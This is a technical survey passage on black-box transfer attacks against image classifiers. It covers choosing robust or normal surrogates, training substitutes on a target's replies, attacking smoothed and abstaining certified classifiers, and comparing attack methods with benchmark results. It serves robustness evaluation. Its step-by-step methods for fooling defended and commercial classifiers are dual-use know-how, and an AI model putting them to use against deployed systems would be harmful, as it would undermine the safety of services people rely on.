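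A surrogate from the target's architecture family helps if both were trained normally. Awad and colleagues attacked a 201-layer DenseNet that labelled 74.8% of ordinary ImageNet pictures correctly. Images made on a 121-layer DenseNet cut its accuracy to 8.5%, while images made on a very different model, a small vision transformer, cut it only to 34.3%. A shared architecture doesn't help when the training differs. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) attacked an adversarially trained ResNet-50 with images made on a normally trained one. At 4/255, a basic attack fooled the surrogate every time and the target 0.4% of the time.

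Adversarial training attacks the network while it learns. At each step, the software alters the training pictures to increase the network's loss, which measures how wrong its answers are, and then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered pictures. With weights θ, picture x, correct label y and training budget ε, the goal is

minimise over θ the average of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of loss(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

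Training only approximates the inner maximum with a practical attack, so the resulting network resists known attacks better, but its robustness is unproven. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, distributes many such networks and ranks them by accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of white-box attacks. Fenaux and colleagues took 71 defended CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench.

An ensemble lets the attacker look for a change that fools several models at once, in the hope that it will also fool the target. Which models are in the ensemble matters more than how many there are. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) tested BASES, an attack that adjusts the weight of each surrogate according to the target's responses to queries. With ten normally trained surrogates, BASES succeeded on 1.26% of pictures against Swin-L, an adversarially trained transformer. With a few adversarially trained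 surrogates, it succeeded on 12.55%. Because BASES is a hybrid attack, part of its success comes from the queries, but the comparison still shows the benefit of matching the surrogates to the target.

### Training a surrogate on the target's replies

Papernot and colleagues designed their query-training method for an attacker who knows neither the target's design nor its training data and can afford only a limited number of queries. The method works as follows:

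1. Collect a small set of seed images that represent the task, such as 100 photographs covering the ten CIFAR-10 classes, and choose a network design for the surrogate.
2. Submit each image to the target and record the label it returns.
3. Train the surrogate on the labelled images.
4. Use the surrogate to make a new synthetic image from each existing one.
5. Add the synthetic images to the set, obtain their labels from the target, and train again. Repeat until the query budget runs out or the surrogate stops improving.

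The fourth step is called Jacobian-based dataset augmentation. The surrogate's Jacobian is a table of slopes that gives, for each class score and each input value, how fast the score changes as the value changes. Let O(x) be the label that the target gave to image x, and let J(x)[O(x)] be the row of the table for that class. The new image is

x′ = x + λ · sgn( J(x)[O(x)] )

The function sgn keeps only the sign of each slope, so every colour value moves up or down by the same step λ, which is a tenth of the full range when λ = 0.1. This is much larger than an attack would allow, but the synthetic images only need to be informative and don't need to look realistic. They lie in directions where the surrogate's output changes, which is where the target's labels are most likely to correct it.

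Each round doubles the set, and every new image costs one query. Starting from n seed images, ρ rounds of augmentation require n · 2^ρ queries in total. With 100 seeds and six rounds, that is 6,400. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), a follow-up by Papernot and two colleagues, slows this growth with reservoir sampling, a way of drawing a fixed-size random sample. The set doubles for the first σ rounds, and each later round adds only κ new images, for a total of

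n · 2^σ + κ (ρ − σ)

Starting with 100 seeds, doubling the set for three rounds and then adding 400 new images in each of three further rounds cuts the total from 6,400 queries to 2,000.

The target can be any kind of classifier. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes that only the surrogate has to be differentiable, meaning that its gradients must exist, and lists decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers among the targets this method has fooled. In a certified target, a vote over noisy copies returns a label that jumps from one class to another, and a gate adds a further jump to ⊥, but an attacker can still train a smooth imitation.

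The method has worked well against undefended commercial services. According to *A Review of Adversarial Attacks in Computer Vision* (2023), Papernot and colleagues reached success rates of 96.19% and 88.94% against classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google. *Stochastic Substitute Training* (2018) notes that many researchers have since used the method to argue that their own defences withstand black-box attacks. Since an attack may fail only because the surrogate is poor, a tester should report how often the surrogate and target agree on images outside both the seed set and the augmented data.

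### When the target refuses or its replies vary

Papernot and colleagues' method needs a label for every query. The label is the training target in step 3 and determines which row of the Jacobian is used in step 4. A reply of ⊥ provides no label for either step, and an evaluator can handle this in three ways.

**Dropping the refused images** requires no change to the software, but it wastes queries and slows the growth of the training set. If the target refuses 30% of the images in every round, six rounds starting from 100 seeds use about 2,400 queries and produce about 1,700 labelled images, compared with 6,400 labelled images if the target always answers. The missing images also matter more than their number suggests. A gate keeps accepted images with different labels more than 2ε apart, so a surrogate trained only on accepted images has no data on where in that gap the boundary between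 classes lies.

The attacker can **treat ⊥ as an extra class**, so that a CIFAR-10 surrogate has eleven outputs and learns from every reply. The attacker can then also use the surrogate to predict whether the target would probably refuse a particular image. But refused images have no common appearance, because they lie in the gaps between all the other classes. If the target refuses most synthetic images, the surrogate may learn to output ⊥ for almost every input. For refused images, the augmentation step should use the row for the highest-scoring ordinary class, since the row for ⊥ would push them towards more refusals.

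If the attacker knows that the target is a GloRo network and knows its certification radius, they can train a surrogate with the same construction. The surrogate then doesn't have to learn abstention as an extra image class.

**Querying a version that never abstains.** An evaluator who controls the target can switch the gate off while training the surrogate and switch it on again to score the attack. *A cryptographic approach to black box adversarial machine learning* did this with its voting group of networks. Every query then returns a label, even near the boundary. This gives the attacker information an outsider would not have, so a successful attack may overstate the risk from outsiders. It can also understate the risk, because a surrogate trained without the gate does not learn which images the gate accepts, and an attack that stops just past the boundary will mostly produce refusals.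 Evaluators who use this option should disclose it and should push the images well into the wrong class before submitting them.

Noise can also make the target give different replies to the same image. Suppose a smoothed target runs PREDICT with 100 noisy copies and an error rate of 0.001. If its base classifier labels 60% of all noisy copies of an image "cat" and 40% "dog", PREDICT gets the 67 "cat" votes it needs to answer in about 9% of queries and abstains in nearly all the others. An attacker who submits the image once will probably see ⊥, but one who submits it ten times has about a 60% chance of seeing "cat" at least once.

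Repeated queries can recover labels near the boundary that a single query would miss. The attacker can also train the surrogate on the proportions of the different replies, which carry more information than any one label. Repetition is useless against a Lipschitz gate because the same image always gets the same reply. Against PREDICT, wrong labels are rare enough to do little harm in training, but this protection depends on the abstention rule. Without that rule, when the vote is almost tied, the label changes from one query to the next nearly as often as a coin toss. An evaluator who queries a version that never abstains should therefore use more noisy copies or average several replies.

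### Should the surrogate itself be robust?

Four recent studies compare normal and adversarially trained surrogates. All four found that adversarially trained surrogates are better against adversarially trained targets, but their findings differ for normal targets.

Djilani and colleagues compared two surrogates with the same network design, one trained normally and one trained adversarially. They attacked one normal target and four defended ones, using 5,000 ImageNet validation images and a perturbation budget of 4/255. An attack succeeded if it changed the target's label. Across the attacks, the normal surrogate's success rate was 35.19 percentage points higher than the adversarially trained surrogate's against the normal target, but 6.42 points lower against the defended targets.

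Fenaux and colleagues ran nine attacks on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Their CIFAR-10 targets were 12 normal and 66 defended models, attacked at 8/255 on the whole test set. They picked three defended surrogates for each dataset: the worst, the median and the best under white-box AutoAttack. They measured the target's error rate, which includes images it misclassified before the attack, so the attack's effect is the increase over the original error rate.

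Awad and colleagues adversarially trained 36 network architectures. They then used small models from four families to attack eight larger architectures on 2,000 ImageNet images, with a perturbation budget of 16/255. They included a normally trained and an adversarially trained version of every surrogate and target. They counted images that the target already misclassified before the attack as errors under attack.

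Wang and colleagues avoided that complication by using 500 images that every model in a comparison labelled correctly before the attack. They tested four normal and four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers, mainly at 4/255. They deliberately used a simple attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly moves the image in the direction that increases the surrogate's loss.

The table gives attack success rates in per cent for Djilani and Wang, and percentage points of accuracy lost for Fenaux and Awad. For Awad, the loss is the average accuracy on unaltered images minus the average accuracy under attack.

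| Study, data and budget | Robust target, normal surrogate | Robust target, robust surrogate | Normal target, normal surrogate | Normal target, robust surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Djilani and colleagues, ImageNet, 4/255, GHOST attack, with Swin-L as the robust target | 0.5 | 8.2 | 49.4 | 18.0 |
| Fenaux and colleagues, CIFAR-10, 8/255, average of nine attacks, median defended surrogate | 2.5 | 9.0 | 71.4 | 20.9 |
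| Fenaux and colleagues, ImageNet, 4/255, same averages | 1.7 | 4.2 | 33.2 | 8.2 |
| Awad and colleagues, ImageNet, 16/255 | 16.2 | 51.2 | 45.4 | 51.7 |
| Wang and colleagues, ImageNet, 4/255, PGD, with ResNet-50 as the robust target | 0.4 | 7.1 | – | – |
| Wang and colleagues, ImageNet, 16/255, PGD, three normal targets | – | – | 6.2 | 78.3 |

Testing a robust target with only normal surrogates can make it look much safer than it is. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Fenaux and colleagues, the best attack with a normal surrogate lowered the defended targets' accuracy by an average of 4.61 points, while the best attack with a defended surrogate lowered it by 17.19 points.

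Even a robust surrogate can miss most of a target's weakness. Wang and colleagues found that attacks transferred between different adversarially trained classifiers had an average success rate of 5.8% at 4/255, while the same attack run directly on each classifier succeeded on 14.2% to 42.0% of images. They suggest dividing the transfer rate by the target's white-box rate to distinguish a poorly matched surrogate from a strong target. Their robust Swin-B surrogate fooled the robust ViT-B target on 13.6% of images, about a third of that target's white-box rate of 42.0%. An evaluator who has the target's weights can report this ratio.

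### Why the studies disagree about normal targets

The most obvious difference is the budget. Normal surrogates did better against normal targets at 4/255 and 8/255, while robust surrogates did better at 16/255. Awad and colleagues suggest a reason, based on maps of which parts of a picture influenced each network. For an ostrich, the adversarially trained network relied on the head, body and legs, while the normal network relied on feather texture and patches of background. An attack on a robust surrogate has to damage features that most classifiers use. A small budget may not be enough to do this, but with a large one the damage carries over to almost any target. The ostrich is only one example, but it fits the account of Ilyas and colleagues, in which normal networks depend on patterns too faint for people to notice.

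Wang and colleagues warn that attacks at 16/255 may succeed because they damage the image in general, not because they exploit a weakness that the two models share. But the size of the change cannot fully explain the success, because PGD images made with a normal surrogate at the same 16/255 fooled the other normal targets only 6.2% of the time.

The choice of attack also matters. PGD transfers poorly from a normal surrogate, while several attacks in the other studies were designed to transfer. Using one of these, OPS, Wang and colleagues raised the normal surrogate's average at 16/255 from 6.2% to 71.9%, close to what the robust surrogate achieved with plain PGD. A better attack therefore removes most of the robust surrogate's apparent advantage on normal targets in that experiment.

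Networks described as "robust" also differ widely in how robust they are. Awad and colleagues trained at a budget of only 2/255 and attacked at 16/255. Their adversarially trained DenseNet121 labelled 63.5% of unaltered pictures correctly but only 8.1% under a white-box attack at 5/255, so it had little robustness left at 16/255. The fall in accuracy to 13.16% when one such model was used as the surrogate to attack another is therefore less surprising than the paper suggests. The surrogates were also only mildly robust, which may be an advantage. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* studies surrogates trained on slightly altered pictures, and Djilani and colleagues describe their work as complementary because it covers extremely robust models.

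Even in the results of Awad and colleagues, robust surrogates have only a small advantage on normal targets, about 6 points on average, compared with 35 points on robust targets. For some closely related pairs, the normal surrogate works better. Attacks crafted on the normal DenseNet121 reduced the normal DenseNet201's accuracy to 8.5%, while those crafted on the adversarially trained DenseNet121 reduced it to 12.0%.

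The datasets probably explain less, since Fenaux and colleagues found the same pattern on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The effects were larger on CIFAR-10, but they also used twice the budget there. The studies differ in several ways at once, so they do not show how much each difference contributes.

### How robust, and robust in what way

Among defended surrogates, more robust models do not clearly produce more successful attacks. Fenaux and colleagues ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 models by accuracy under white-box AutoAttack, drew one at random from each tenth of the ranking, and used those ten to attack the other defended models. For each of the nine attacks, the correlation between the surrogate's robustness and the success of its adversarial images was between −0.5 and 0.5. Every model in the comparison was defended, so this result does not contradict the advantage of defended surrogates over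 normal ones.

Ten surrogates are too few to rule out a moderate link, because a correlation across ten points must exceed about 0.63 to be significant at the usual 5% level. A correlation coefficient would also miss a peak in the middle of the range, and on CIFAR-10 the median surrogate did slightly better on average than both the worst and the best. The top model on the leaderboard is therefore not necessarily the best surrogate, and it is worthwhile for a tester to try two or three.

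Similar training seems to matter because it produces similar weaknesses. Djilani and colleagues used 1,000 images to compare the gradients of surrogates and targets, which show how each input value affects the loss. Robust targets had gradients closer to those of robust surrogates than to those of normal ones, even when the designs and sizes were very different. Wang and colleagues labelled each colour value in an image by whether it raises the loss, lowers it or hardly affects it. The resulting maps were similar between robust classifiers but almost unrelated in pairs that included a normal one. Both results are correlations, but they are consistent with the pattern of transfer.

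Some attacks undo the surrogate's robustness before using it. For example, LGV continues to train the surrogate at a high learning rate and collects the networks produced along the way. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Fenaux and colleagues, LGV with the best defended surrogate lowered the accuracy of normal targets by 89.5 points, almost as much as with a normal surrogate, but lowered that of defended targets by only 3.8 points. They suspect, as do Djilani and colleagues, that the extra training gradually removes the effects of adversarial training. A tester who chooses a robust surrogate should check that it is still robust when the attack uses it.

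The target may also combine several models. One of the defended targets that Djilani and colleagues attacked combines an adversarially trained network with a normal one. It ranks second on the RobustBench list for ImageNet, yet several attacks made on normal surrogates fooled it more often than older models with plain adversarial training. The researchers suggest that the attacks exploited its normal component. An attack on a target made of several models should therefore use surrogates that resemble each of them.

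When the tester does not know whether the target is defended, a robust surrogate is usually the safer choice. Fenaux and colleagues modeled the decision as a game in which the attacker picks an attack and a type of surrogate while the defender picks a type of target. The attacker's best strategy was to use a defended surrogate every time on CIFAR-10 and about 96% of the time on ImageNet. This result assumes that the defender also chooses well, which nearly always means deploying a defended model. Against an undefended model, an attack using the same strategy would lose most of its effectiveness.

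### What changes for a certified or abstaining target

None of the four studies reports robustness certificates for its targets or lets them abstain. Fenaux and colleagues mention provable defences as a category and say their models cover the various types of defence, but they score every model by the label it returns. Wang and colleagues exclude detectors that reject suspicious images, arguing that a detector acts like an additional normal classifier and would not create shared weaknesses in the same way.

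Their most striking result, an average success rate of 80.4% at 4/255, concerns purifiers, which clean an image before a classifier labels it. Some purifiers add random noise, as smoothing does, but the result is limited evidence about black-box attacks on smoothed targets because the surrogate contained the same classifier as the target, with only the purifier replaced. An attacker who cannot see the target's weights would not normally have a copy of its classifier.

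Robust surrogates are therefore a reasonable starting choice for attacking certified targets, but these studies do not test them on such targets. Smoothed and Lipschitz classifiers might share weaknesses with adversarially trained models, or mainly with models built the same way. A careful test would report separate results for a normally trained surrogate, an adversarially trained one, and one built like the target, such as a public noise-trained network for a smoothed target.

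The budgets also need adjusting. An ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 on a 224 by 224 ImageNet picture allows an ℓ2 change of up to about 6.1, while the ImageNet certificates discussed earlier reach an ℓ2 radius of about 1. The success rates in the table are therefore for attacks far outside the certified region.

The four studies also count an image as a success whenever the target's label is wrong, even if the image is just past the decision boundary, where a gate would refuse it. A tester therefore cannot apply their success rates to a gated target.

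## Crafting the images and spending queries

An attacker with a suitable surrogate uses its gradients to change the image within the perturbation budget so that the surrogate's loss increases.

### The basic update rules

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sgn( ∇loss(x, y) )

Here y is the correct label and ∇loss(x, y) is the gradient of the surrogate's loss at the image x. With a budget of 8/255, almost every colour value moves up or down by 8 levels, and the software then clips any value outside the valid range.

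The gradient can change along the way, so projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and recalculates it each time:

x_{t+1} = Π( x_t + α · sgn( ∇loss(x_t, y) ) )

The step size is α, and Π moves any value outside the budget back to the nearest allowed value. PGD usually starts from a random point within the budget. Iterative FGSM (I-FGSM) is the same method started from the original picture.

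The momentum version, MI-FGSM, follows a running total of the gradients:

g_{t+1} = μ g_t + ∇loss(x_t, y) / ‖∇loss(x_t, y)‖₁

x_{t+1} = Π( x_t + α · sgn( g_{t+1} ) )

Dividing by ‖∇loss‖₁, the sum of the gradient's absolute values, puts every step on the same scale. The factor μ sets how much of the earlier total remains. Suppose μ = 1 and the scaled gradients for one colour value over three steps are in the ratio 3, −1, 2. The value would move up, down and up again without momentum, but with momentum it moves up all three times because the running totals are in the ratio 3, 2, 4.

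These rules suit an ℓ∞ budget. Against an ℓ2-certified target, the attacker can instead step along the gradient divided by its ℓ2 length and scale the total change down to length ε whenever it is longer. This puts more of the budget into the colour values that affect the loss most.

### Why extra steps can hurt, and what helps

More steps make an attack stronger on the surrogate but not necessarily on the target. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) compared more than a hundred attacks on 1,000 ImageNet-type pictures at 16/255, mostly with a ResNet-50 surrogate. FGSM fooled the surrogate on 49.2% of pictures and a different network, VGG-16, on 54.6%. Ten steps of I-FGSM fooled the surrogate on 99.6% but VGG-16 on only 36.5%, because the extra steps fitted the change to peculiarities of the surrogate. Adding momentum raised the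 VGG-16 figure to 57.9%, because it favours directions that persist from one step to the next.

The attacker can reduce the same overfitting by varying the picture, or by varying the model with an ensemble. To vary the picture, the attacker resizes, shifts or mixes it before each gradient calculation, so the change has to work on many versions of it.

*Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks* (2023) relates transfer to the flatness of each model's loss and the distance between the finished image and each model's own worst-case image. A second-order approximation shows why both matter. If p_i is a nearby image at which model i's loss peaks, then for an image x close to it

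loss_i(x) ≳ loss_i(p_i) − ½ ‖H_i‖ · ‖x − p_i‖²

H_i is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss at the peak, and its size ‖H_i‖ measures how sharply the loss curves there. If the peak is flat, or x is close to it, x keeps most of the peak loss. An image in a flat region for several surrogates is therefore more likely to stay harmful on a target whose peak lies elsewhere.

Attacks with good theory behind them have not always performed better. CWA, which looks for such shared flat regions, averaged 59.7% in tests by Wang, Ge and colleagues, compared with 66.8% for weighting the same four surrogates equally. Their review recommends adaptive weights over equal ones, but its best adaptive method averaged only 67.1%. All these averages include results on the four surrogates themselves.

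The benefit of using four normal surrogates varied widely across defences. Compared with MI-FGSM on ResNet-50 alone, the plain ensemble raised the success rate from 17.9% to 63.0% against HGD, which removes noise from an image before classifying it. Against an adversarially trained target, the ensemble raised the rate only from 40.6% to 43.4%.

### The 2026 ranking

The table gives success rates in per cent for some of the single-surrogate attacks that Wang, Ge and colleagues tested. Their review labels one defence "RS", the usual abbreviation for randomized smoothing. DiffPure is a purifier. The average covers 13 models, including the surrogate.

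| Attack | Main addition | VGG-16 | Swin | Adversarially trained | RS | DiffPure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | None | 36.5 | 15.7 | 39.7 | 26.2 | 8.7 | 27.7 |
| MI-FGSM | Momentum | 57.9 | 28.1 | 40.6 | 27.4 | 13.3 | 38.3 |
| DIM | Random resizing and padding | 71.0 | 45.3 | 41.4 | 28.8 | 19.9 | 49.6 |
| MEF | Search for flat regions | 95.3 | 88.3 | 47.6 | 41.2 | 44.3 | 77.5 |
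| DRA | Fine-tuning the surrogate | 96.8 | 86.4 | 70.8 | 85.7 | 75.3 | 86.4 |
| OPS | Random transformations and perturbations | 98.8 | 96.3 | 60.9 | 69.4 | 88.9 | 91.2 |

OPS has the highest average, but DRA does better against the adversarially trained and RS targets, so a tester attacking a smoothed target should not choose an attack by its overall average. DRA fine-tunes the surrogate so that its gradients follow the data distribution more closely.

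The low figures in the RS column are hard to interpret because the review counts every wrong label on an adversarial image as a success, even if the target would have misclassified the original image. The weakest attacks all score about 26% against RS, so much of that figure may be ordinary error. The budget of 16/255 is also far larger than any certificate discussed earlier covers.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues, whose study of robust surrogates appeared in the previous section, recommend 4/255 as the main setting for attacks that accept any wrong label. The ranking of attacks may change at that budget. For targeted attacks, which need one particular wrong label, they recommend 16/255, because most achieve almost nothing at 4/255. Even at 16/255, targeted attacks usually fail against most defences. In the targeted tests of Wang, Ge and colleagues, L2T, which learns its own mix of image transformations,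 averaged 56.6% but scored 0.0% against RS. OPS averaged 37.7% but scored 36.3% against RS.

Newer attacks are not always better. VMI-FGSM, which averages gradients from around the image, scored 52.7%, while the later AI-FGTM and AdaMSI-FGM scored 36.3% and 39.9%. The review attributes such cases to unfair comparisons in the original papers. Its own comparison runs every attack for ten steps, but some attacks calculate several gradients per step and so use more computation.

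### When input diversity backfires

Many recent attacks include input diversity (DI) by default. At each step, with probability p, DI randomly shrinks the image and pads it back to its original size. Jiang and Chen (2026) found in *The Scissors Effect* that DI helps attacks that use normally trained surrogates but often hurts those that use adversarially trained ones.

The experiment used MI-FGSM for ten steps on 1,000 images and varied only the surrogate and the probability p of applying DI at each step. The targets were normally trained models, four on ImageNet and two on CIFAR-10. The table gives average success rates without DI and the change in percentage points when DI was applied at every step.

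| Dataset and budget | Surrogate | Without DI | Change with DI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 16/255 | Normal ResNet-50 | 43.9% | +14.9 |
| ImageNet, 16/255 | Robust, Engstrom | 76.0% | −9.9 |
| ImageNet, 16/255 | Robust, Salman | 82.1% | −7.5 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Normal ResNet-18 | 83.9% | +0.5 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Robust, Engstrom | 29.1% | −8.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Robust, Rice | 24.9% | −7.1 |

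The gain for the normal CIFAR-10 surrogate was small, but it peaked at 3.9 points at p = 0.4. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the effects stayed within 1.5 points of zero and the pattern did not hold. On ImageNet, the robust surrogate was still the better choice with DI, but a tester who left DI on would have underestimated the attack.

Jiang and Chen explain this as a trade-off between bias and variance. Resizing moves every surrogate's gradient away from the one the attacker wants, but averaging over resized pictures removes random variation. Normal networks' gradients have much more of this variation than robust networks' do. Resizing had about four times as much effect as shifting the picture. They offer this trade-off as a possible explanation, since a simplified model shows only that such a reversal is possible.

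They also built a test for whether to switch DI on, based on how consistent the surrogate's gradients are. It correctly predicted whether DI would help or hurt on seven unseen ImageNet surrogates, but had no measured advantage over looking up the surrogate's training method, which is enough for most testers. The study covers only surrogates adversarially trained for ℓ∞ attacks, so a tester with a smoothed or ℓ2-robust surrogate should try the attack both with and without DI.

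### Gradients for a smoothed target

An attack that follows the gradient at the image itself may fool one network on that exact input but barely change a smoothed target's vote. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019), by Salman and colleagues, adapted the attack to smoothed classifiers. Training on the resulting images substantially raised certified ℓ2 robustness on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

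A vote count has no useful gradient, because a tiny change to the picture usually alters no individual vote. The attacker can replace each vote with the probability p that the surrogate's base classifier gives to the correct class. For m noisy copies, the loss becomes

loss(x′) = −log( (1/m) · Σ p(x′ + η_i) )

The attacker calculates the gradient for each noisy copy and combines them. With two classes, if the attacker averages the copies' probabilities before taking the logarithm, each copy's contribution is weighted by p(1 − p), where p is the probability the model assigns to the class in the loss for that copy. If the attacker instead calculates a logarithmic loss for each copy and then averages the losses, the weight is 1 − p.

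An attacker may have already won one copy, with p = 0.01, while another is still undecided, with p = 0.5. Averaging their separate losses gives the won copy about twice the weight of the undecided one. Taking the loss of the average prediction instead gives the undecided copy about 25 times the weight of the won one, so the attack concentrates on votes it can still change.

Averaging the gradient over more copies makes its direction steadier. With 16 independent copies, the random part of the average is a quarter as large as with one. A ten-step attack then needs 160 gradient calculations per image, all on the attacker's own computer.

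The attack works only if the surrogate classifies noisy images reasonably well. A normally trained surrogate may mislabel most noisy copies before the attack starts, so its gradients would provide little information about the target. A base classifier trained on noisy images is a better surrogate, ideally with the same σ as the target. An attacker who does not know σ can average gradients from several such networks.

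The attacker can also run the vote on the surrogate before submitting anything. To pass a gate with radius 0.25 and σ = 0.25, a wrong class needs more than 84% of the votes from the noisy copies, because Φ(1) = 0.84. An image that gets 55% of the surrogate's votes for the wrong class would probably be refused, so the attacker should keep optimizing it toward that class if the budget allows.

### When the surrogate has no usable gradients

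Sometimes the attacker can only query the surrogate, perhaps because it runs on a rented service. If it returns class scores, the attacker can estimate the gradient one colour value at a time. With e_i for a change to value i alone and h for a small step, the estimate is

slope_i ≈ [ loss(x + h e_i) − loss(x − h e_i) ] / 2h

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so estimating one gradient takes 6,144 queries, two per value, and ten steps take 61,440. *Attacking deep networks with surrogate-based adversarial black-box methods is easy*, by Lord, Mueller and Bertinetto, describes this growth in queries with image size as the common problem of attacks that estimate gradients from scores. Random directions take fewer queries but give a rougher estimate. With 100 random directions, the estimate has a correlation of only about 0.18 with the true CIFAR-10 gradient, even if every measurement is exact.

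A surrogate that returns only labels gives no sign that a small change has helped unless the label flips. Noise gets around this. If q(x) is the share of noisy copies that receive the correct label, its gradient is

∇q(x) = (1/σ²) · E[ η · 1( f(x + η) = y ) ]

The attacker adds random noise patterns η to the picture, sets to zero those that change the label, averages all the patterns and divides by σ². This estimates the gradient of the smoothed surrogate without using the gradient of f, but the estimate is noisy when the picture has thousands of values. If the attacker has many pictures to alter, training a differentiable copy of the surrogate may take less computation. These queries all go to the surrogate, so they don't count toward the attacker's query limit at the target.

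### Do queries to the target improve the images?

Lord and colleagues argued in 2022 that a few queries make a transfer attack almost certain to succeed. Their method, GFCS, takes a step along a surrogate's gradient and queries the target for its class scores. It keeps the step if the gap between the target's original top class and the competing class has narrowed. Otherwise, it tries the opposite direction and any remaining surrogates. If none of these helps, it tries random combinations of a surrogate's class-score gradients. For one common ImageNet network, this limits the search to 1,000 dimensions instead of 268,203.

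They attacked 2,000 correctly labelled ImageNet pictures per target, with an ℓ2 limit of about 12 for a 224 by 224 picture and up to 10,000 queries. With one ResNet-152 surrogate, the success rate was 99.90% for VGG-16, 99.85% for ResNet-50 and 98.60% for Inception-v3, with medians of 6, 4 and 18 queries respectively.

In the GFCS ablation, using more surrogates raised the success rate against every target. Without the random fallback, GFCS succeeded on 58.55%, 75.90% and 38.25% of images against the same targets with one surrogate, and on 98.65%, 96.50% and 80.20% with four. Both versions still used queries to decide which steps to keep, so these rates do not show how well unrefined images would have done.

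*TransferBench* (Brau, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) added a comparison between attacks that combine several surrogates with queries and attacks that don't use the target's replies. It covered 17 settings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The project's website lists 16 settings, 15 attacks and 11 target models. The published attacks include GFCS and BASES, and use between 3 and 20 surrogates.

The benchmark has three kinds of scenario: surrogates similar to the target, surrogates from different model families, and similar surrogates with robust targets. The published attacks did worse than the baselines in every scenario. Success depended mostly on the choice of surrogates and fell sharply when they came from other families. Brau, Pintor and colleagues found that refining the surrogates' weights never improved on a plain average of the surrogates. Leaving the weights unchanged and querying the target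 only to check whether an image had worked did better than refining them. Robust targets remained an open problem for all the attacks.

*TransferBench* does not contradict the high success rates that Lord and colleagues measured. They compared GFCS mainly with other query attacks, on undefended targets and with a generous query limit. *TransferBench* tests whether the attacker needed the refinement at all, and it is the stronger evidence on that question because it includes query-free baselines and a wider choice of surrogates. A tester with few queries should work on the surrogates first, then use the queries to try several finished images. The report should give separate success rates for the first image and for the best of several.

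GFCS also needs class scores, which PREDICT does not return. Even if a smoothed target returned its vote shares, each share estimated from 100 noisy copies would have a standard error of up to 5 percentage points. Many useful steps would change the vote by less than that, so GFCS could not reliably identify them.

### Contract And Conquer

Two attacks use queries to prove something about success. Chistyakova and Pautov (2026), in *Contract And Conquer*, repeatedly train a small copy of the target around one picture and attack the copy. Each round works as follows:

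1. Train the surrogate on labels from the target. The first set contains the picture itself and 299 similar ones.
2. Use MI-FGSM to find an image z_j that fools the surrogate.
3. Submit z_j to the target, and stop if the target gives it the same wrong label.
4. Otherwise, add z_j and the target's label to the training set, shrink the search region around z_j and repeat.

The search starts within an ℓ∞ distance δ of the picture. In each round, the region shrinks so that the next image lies within t times the previous distance, where t is below 1. The proof needs the surrogate to reproduce every label in its training set with a score lead of more than 2κ, and its scores to change no faster than γ per unit of ℓ∞ distance. The attack on the surrogate must also succeed in every round. The target must then yield an adversarial image by the round j at which

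t^(j−1) · δ ≤ κ/γ

By then, z_j is so close to z_{j−1} that the surrogate has to give both the same label. The surrogate learned the label of z_{j−1} from the target, and by assumption the surrogate mislabels z_j. The target must therefore have mislabelled z_{j−1}.

The guarantee depends mostly on the assumption that the surrogate attack always succeeds. If a sound certificate covers the whole search region, the target labels every z_j correctly and the surrogate learns those labels. Eventually the shrinking region contains no image that fools the surrogate, and the assumption fails. The guarantee therefore does not show that the attack can defeat such a certificate. Chistyakova and Pautov say that a tester can check the assumptions in practice, but they list weakening this one as future work.

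The number of rounds may also be large. The experiments use δ = 0.125, t = 0.99 and, in most cases, 500 queries, 300 of them for the first training set. If each of the other 200 were enough for one round, the search distance would shrink only to about 0.017, so the proof would apply within the query limit only if κ/γ were at least that large.

On 100 CIFAR-10 images per target, the attack always succeeded against undefended ResNet-50 and ViT-B models. The average ℓ∞ change was between 0.050 and 0.070, or about 13/255 to 18/255, well above the usual 8/255. When the ViT-B returned only labels, the average was 0.070, almost the same as the 0.071 of GeoDA, a direct query attack that succeeded on 94% of images. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well the attack would work at 8/255 or against a robust target.

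### The certifiable black-box attack

Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Certifiable Black-Box Attacks with Randomized Adversarial Examples*, apply the idea of smoothing to the attacker's side. Instead of one adversarial image, they look for a distribution of noisy images around a centre x′ that fools the target with at least a chosen probability:

P( f(x′ + η) ≠ y ) ≥ p

The attacker submits many noisy versions of the centre and counts how many the target mislabels. From this count, the attacker computes a lower confidence bound on the target's true error rate, just as CERTIFY does for the share of correct votes. For example, if all 1,000 samples fool the target, the true rate is at least 99.3% with 99.9% confidence. The attacker can then submit new images from the same distribution without first checking that they work.

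To find a starting centre, Hong and colleagues can use a public feature extractor, a network that turns a picture into a list of learned patterns. They again use noise-averaged gradients, this time to move the picture so that its features change as much as possible on average over noisy copies. They then shift the centre back towards the original picture to make the change smaller. With Gaussian noise, the argument behind the smoothing radius also gives how far the centre can safely move. A distribution with a proven rate of 99.3% can move by about 1.18σ in any direction and still fool the target at least 90% of the time.

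The guarantee assumes that the target behaves the same way during the label count and the later attack. The samples must be independent and come from the distribution the attacker will use in that attack. A target that adds fresh noise to each query can meet these conditions, because the count then reflects both the sampling randomness and the target's noise. The guarantee does not apply if the target changes its rules after detecting the queries.

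The guarantee also does not keep images within a fixed perturbation budget. On CIFAR-10, noise with σ = 0.02 has a typical ℓ2 length of about 1.1, excluding the distance between the centre and the original image. A tester with an ℓ2 budget would need to shorten each oversized change before querying the target and bound the success rate of the resulting images.

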